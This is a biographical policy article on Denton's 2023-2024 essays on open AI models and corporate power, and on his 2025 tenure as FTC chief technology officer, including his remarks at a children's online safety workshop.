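Denton wrote that the "real existential threat" of AI was therefore the "all-too-immediate danger of unaccountable tech giants" that owned society's most powerful tools. He dismissed "a sentient superintelligence" as speculation. He went further than he had on the podcast, where he had objected mainly to the effect of doomsday talk on lawmaking.

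The contrast is too sharp. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, mostly fear that it would pursue harmful goals competently, which it could do without being sentient. A company that answers to nobody would also be a bad owner for such a system, so the two dangers can add to each other. The choice between them matters for Denton's remedy. If very capable models are dangerous in themselves, publishing them spreads the danger, because no company can recall weights that others have copied.

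### Whether openness reduces concentration

Three months before Denton's essay, Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made a similar complaint in MIT Technology Review about corporate power but took a different view of open source. In *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech* (2023), they argued that almost every AI startup and laboratory depended on Microsoft, Amazon or Google for the computers to train its models and for access to customers. OpenAI had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to its models in return for computing power, and Nvidia had a near monopoly on the most advanced training chips.

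They wrote that open projects also depended on the big companies, because many ran on computing credits or revenue-sharing deals with them. They agreed that open models can be more transparent and easier to reuse and extend, but denied that this affected the concentration of power. Schneier's *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy* (2024), an essay on publicly run AI, likewise stated that Microsoft, Google and Amazon held about two-thirds of the global cloud computing market.

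Two of Denton's own examples support this objection. Nadella listed people, computing power and data alongside intellectual property, and publishing a model would give away only part of that list. Android's code is open, yet in December 2022 Denton had complained about Google's control over how people get apps. Google kept that control despite publishing the code because it owned the main app store.

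Openness helps the businesses Denton was worried about. A company that downloads a model can run it on its own machines or move it between cloud providers, and the maker can't quietly change it or cut off access. This can make customers less dependent, but it gives outsiders little say over who builds the next model. The antitrust enforcement Denton had called for on the podcast would address that more directly, but he did not mention it in the essay. He ended with a general appeal to support "open, transparent AI development" and proposed no law.

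### Whether open release helps China

The essay doesn't mention China either, which is odd given what Denton had written five months earlier. If American companies working in China help its military, as he and Frederick argued, then a published American model should help it too, for free and without a partnership. An American company that refuses to serve Chinese customers still can't stop them from downloading published weights. The Fox News article limited the danger by asking companies to open only "elements" of their technology and "certain foundational AI models", but Denton dropped those limits in Compact.

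The best defence of his position is that countries will use somebody's open models. Knight noted that DeepSeek's app was the most popular in Apple's store in the United States and 51 other countries in January 2025. She warned that users of the hosted version were sending their data to China, and recommended subsidies for American open-source research. This defence has grown stronger since Denton wrote, because Chinese developers now have good models. An American release therefore gives China less, and withholding it leads more countries to use Chinese models. The military objection carried more weight in 2023, when the American lead was larger, and Denton doesn't answer it in either article.

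### Developments up to late 2026

Musk lost his case without a ruling on the question that interested Denton. He refiled it in federal court in 2024, and after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland decided on May 18, 2026 that he had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it immediately, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). Musk called it a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

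OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. That valuation was more than ten times the figure in Denton's essay. A cloud provider and a chip maker were among OpenAI's largest backers, much as Kak, Myers West and Whittaker would have predicted.

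Chinese developers now make the best open-weight models. Bret Swanson, who directs Heritage's current technology center, wrote in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* (2026) that two new Chinese models should jolt Americans out of their "fashionable AI fears".

Officials have begun to treat powerful models as dangerous in themselves. In 2026 the White House considered requiring government tests and approval before companies release new models, according to the advocacy group Encode. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said such models should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The immediate concern was that systems such as Anthropic's Mythos might threaten cybersecurity, whether or not they are sentient and whatever a company's politics.

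Swanson sees a partnership between government and "Big AI", formed in the name of safety, as "the ultimate threat". He shares Denton's fear of concentrated control. But he complains that state legislators are introducing thousands of bills against AI, whereas Denton complained in 2023 that Congress had written too few.

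## Chief technology officer at the Federal Trade Commission

At the FTC, Denton could advise on investigations of the companies he had criticised at Heritage, but not decide cases against them. He held the post for at most ten months. Nearly everything on record about that time comes from press coverage of his appointment and one panel discussion.

### The Office of Technology

The FTC hired its first chief technologist during the Obama administration to advise on policy questions about new technology, according to the Reuters report on Denton's appointment published in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2020), dated that January, lists the post as vacant and places it within the chairman's office.

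Denton's predecessor, Stephanie Nguyen, had spent more than a decade designing and building digital products and services. She became acting chief technologist in October 2021, and Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, later gave her the job permanently, according to the FTC. In February 2023 the commissioners voted 4-0 to create an Office of Technology with its own staff, and Nguyen led it as chief technology officer.

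The FTC gave the new office three tasks. It helps investigators choose their methods, analyze the data and documents that companies hand over, and design effective remedies. It also advises on projects outside the courts, such as industry studies, policy statements and briefings for Congress. It follows new technology through workshops and consultations with outside researchers. In The Washington Times (2023), Nguyen gave the example of analyzing whether the claims made for an AI product were "snake oil". In such a case, a technologist might tell the FTC's lawyers which test results to demand from the company and whether those results support its advertising. The lawyers would then judge whether the company had broken the law.

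The staff include software and security engineers, data scientists, AI specialists, designers and social scientists, according to the FTC. They do not decide cases, and the commissioners vote on whether to sue. The FTC's strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 (FTC, 2026) assigns the agency's mission to three bureaus, for competition, consumer protection and economics, and lists the Office of Technology among the offices that support them. A chief technology officer therefore has only as much influence as the chairman and the bureaus allow. Outsiders can rarely measure that influence because most advice on investigations stays confidential.

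### The appointment

Denton announced his new job on X on February 10, 2025. Axios reported his hiring the same day, describing him as one of several hires sceptical of Big Tech. An unnamed source at the commission told Axios that Big Tech and anyone else engaged in anticompetitive or illegal behaviour "have been put on notice".

The other three hires held more legal power than Denton. Lucas Croslow, the new general counsel, had been Virginia's deputy solicitor general and had worked on the state's support for the Texas and Florida social media laws. Daniel Guarnera, who took over the Bureau of Competition, came from Biden's Justice Department, where he had played a key role in the case accusing Google of monopolising digital advertising. Chris Mufarrige, at the Bureau of Consumer Protection, had called Big Tech "the issue of our generation". Guarnera's appointment suggests the new leadership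 wanted to continue part of the previous administration's antitrust work. The FTC was still pursuing its cases against Amazon and Meta and investigating Microsoft.

Andrew Ferguson, the new chairman, worried about large technology companies dominating digital markets and public forums, Reuters reported, but he also thought regulators should be wary of getting in the way of American innovation. Denton's record fitted the first concern better. Reuters noted that he told Fox News in July 2023 that Congress should pass AI legislation, and it quoted his article with Frederick on why free countries should write the rules for AI. His office could brief Congress on an AI law, but neither report mentions a plan by Denton to promote one.

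Reuters also pointed out that Heritage's Project 2025, the policy programme that includes *Mandate for Leadership*, had questioned whether the FTC should exist at all. Denton, by contrast, had argued in his 2022 essay on merger fees for giving antitrust enforcers more money.

Denton's background differed from Nguyen's. His FTC biography lists policy research, television commentary and digital strategy, but no engineering or product work. This may not have been a handicap, since the job consists largely of explaining technology to lawyers and officials, and the office had its own engineers. However, he probably relied more on their judgment in technical disputes.

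### The workshop on the attention economy

Denton's only well-documented work in office is his part in a public workshop on June 4, 2025, "The Attention Economy: How Big Tech Firms Exploit Children and Hurt Families". It was the FTC's first major event on children's online safety under Ferguson, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *FTC Outlines Focus on Parental Rights at Child Online Safety Workshop*. According to the FTC's event page, *The Attention Economy*, speakers would discuss how large companies "impose addictive design features", weaken parents' authority and fail to keep harmful content from children, as well as solutions including age checks and parental consent.

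Much of the day concerned the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 law that requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Ferguson argued that the law fails in practice because a child can enter a false date of birth. He wanted Congress to let parents see their children's messages and erase any trace the children had left online. He also warned against regulating "too heavily and too broadly".

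Denton sat on the second panel, on what the FTC could do, with Wes Hodges of Heritage and Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies privacy and automation. Kate White, deputy director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, moderated. She introduced Denton by saying she could not do her work without him and his team, according to the official transcript, the FTC's *The Attention Economy* (2025). Her remark was a courtesy, but it is the only public statement from a colleague that his office helped with consumer protection work. Denton began with the usual disclaimer that his views were his own, not the commission's.

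### Denton's account of targeted advertising

White asked him how targeted advertising affects children. Denton said that people usually treat it as a privacy problem, but that it also "informs every decision the platforms make" about how their apps work. A platform that sells targeted advertisements wants users to stay as long as possible, because each extra minute produces more data about their behaviour, which helps the platform choose and place advertisements that they will click on. Denton traced several features to this motive: frequent notifications, likes, follower counts, comments, and alerts about friends' new posts. He blamed the same features for lost sleep, attention problems and behavioural disorders, and he called children "the collateral damage" of a war for attention.

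Mondaq's *What to Expect From the FTC in Youth Privacy and Online Safety*, a legal briefing, highlighted this argument in its summary of the workshop. Denton described the incentive correctly but overstated how much it explains. People also like to know who has read their posts, so a social network without advertisements might well have likes and comments too. Dating apps, which he had criticised in 2023, earn much of their money from subscriptions. He also cited no research for the medical harms.

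This affects the choice of remedy. The FTC had just revised its COPPA rule so that a company needs separate parental consent before sharing a child's data with third parties, including for targeted advertising. The change limits what advertisers learn about young children. It does little to reduce the time children spend on an app, because a platform that shows everyone the same advertisement still earns more when people stay longer.

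Denton agreed with White that COPPA leaves out teenagers, and he thought that ages 13 to 18 might be the most profitable group. Drawing on his experience as one of the first generation to grow up with Instagram, he said that stories that vanish after 24 hours create "artificial scarcity", so a teenager who stays away for a day misses what everyone at school is discussing. This was his most convincing point about addiction, because it explains why a teenager can't easily leave an app that all their friends use.

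### What he wanted parents, Congress and the FTC to do

Denton told parents they would never fully understand what their children saw, because the apps change constantly and show each user a different feed. He advised them to talk with their children about it. He told lawmakers they had to "take a shot at some point" and pass basic protections, much as he had argued about AI two years earlier.

He proposed that the FTC hold platforms to the promises in their terms of service. This is practical because the law that created the agency already bans deceptive business practices. It is also modest, and consistent with Ferguson's September 2024 argument against using general consumer protection law to solve larger social problems, which the law firm Wiley recalled in *FTC Reviews Its Approach to Kids' Online Activity*. But Denton's proposal leaves most of the design he complained about untouched,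 because a company that never promised to limit notifications could still send hundreds. Hodges went further and supported the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would give platforms a legal duty to reduce harm to minors. Jones suggested treating parental controls as deceptive if they take 13 clicks to find and then don't work.

Denton also supported a right for young people to delete their data when they become adults. COPPA gives parents that right for children under 13, but no federal law gives it to teenagers. To the objection that deletion is technically too hard, he replied that Europe already requires it. He worried most about what companies infer from years of scrolling, which might affect a later insurance application, for example. A law would have to cover those inferences explicitly, because deleting old posts would not remove them.

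### Chatbots and fake intimate images

Denton was worried about AI chatbots that play fictional characters or celebrities. He said that Meta put them in its users' feeds, that other companies sold separate apps clearly aimed at children, and that conversations could turn sexual within five or six messages. He didn't say what test or study that figure came from. He added that many of the apps came from very small developers, so nobody knew where a child's messages went or whether someone might use them for blackmail.

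Denton's Compact essay a year earlier had warned about a few giant companies keeping their models closed. In June 2025 he described a different problem, small developers, and open models make it easier for them to enter the market. Denton did not discuss this tension. The law could resolve it by regulating the finished products sold to children and leaving developers free to publish the underlying models, but he did not propose that either.

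Denton's most specific remarks about the FTC's own work concerned the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed in May. The law makes it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request, a rule the FTC enforces. Denton said the agency would need separate servers to keep this sensitive material away from its other data, and specialised staff who could cope with the work. He credited both points to Ferguson. Denton expected a "staggering" volume of material and asked whether slightly altered copies would escape detection and force victims to start again.

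Denton advised families to make children's accounts private and remove unnecessary photographs, including those that parents had posted. Jones replied that victims were never to blame and that classmates often took the pictures at school, where privacy settings don't help. Denton's advice still leaves strangers with fewer photographs to use. In his closing remarks, he asked the FTC to answer families' complaints quickly instead of letting them disappear into "a black hole".

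### Criticism of the workshop

Critics objected mainly to the choice of speakers. Wiley noted that no technology companies took part, which left "a relatively limited range of viewpoints". The FTC had originally planned the event under Biden, with a title about monopolising children's time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration FTC pitches online regulations aimed at protecting minors*. After the change of leadership, it withdrew an invitation to David Inserra, who studies free expression at the Cato Institute. Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote the Examiner article and noted that free speech experts and makers of parental control tools were also missing.

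Brown (2025) called the workshop a "right-wing values summit" in *FTC Pivots From Competition to Children*, a column for the libertarian magazine Reason. She listed Heritage, the American Principles Project and other conservative groups among the speakers, and complained that Republicans were claiming a bipartisan cause as their own. She also objected that age checks would make adults hand over identity documents or biometric data, an odd request from an agency that protects privacy. The adult industry's trade group, which has a commercial interest, called the event "a strategy session for censorship".

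The programme supports the complaint about balance. Both senators who spoke were Republicans, most outside speakers came from conservative organisations, and the event's title already described the companies as guilty. The FTC brought together parents, safety experts and government leaders, as it had said it would. Some had direct knowledge of the harm, such as Maurine Molak, whose 16-year-old son died by suicide after months of online bullying. An agency may reasonably spend a day listening to such people, but it learns less about possible remedies if nobody there has a reason to disagree.

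This weakened Denton's panel. An engineer from a social media company could have disputed or confirmed his claim that advertising explains so many features, and a free speech lawyer could have asked which of those features Congress may regulate. But Denton may not have chosen the speakers. Ferguson gave the main credit for the event to Jon Schweppe, a policy adviser who had come from the American Principles Project.

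### Other work and departure

No public source credits Denton by name with any other FTC project. The other project he is most likely to have worked on is the agency's inquiry into AI chatbots. At the June workshop, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak called for a study of children's use of chatbots under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information from companies without suing them. The FTC opened its inquiry that September. The Office of Technology lists advising on such studies among its tasks, so its staff may well have helped, but no published source shows that they did or that Denton still led the office then.

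The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025), dated December 5, 2025, lists Ian Mason as acting head of the office, so Denton left between the workshop and that date. He therefore served for at least sixteen weeks but less than ten months. As of December 2026, no public account has surfaced of when he left, whether he resigned or was dismissed, or what he did next.

Mason was still acting chief technology officer in late May 2026, according to the FTC's *Bureau Directors*. By then Hodges had also joined the agency, as director of congressional relations.
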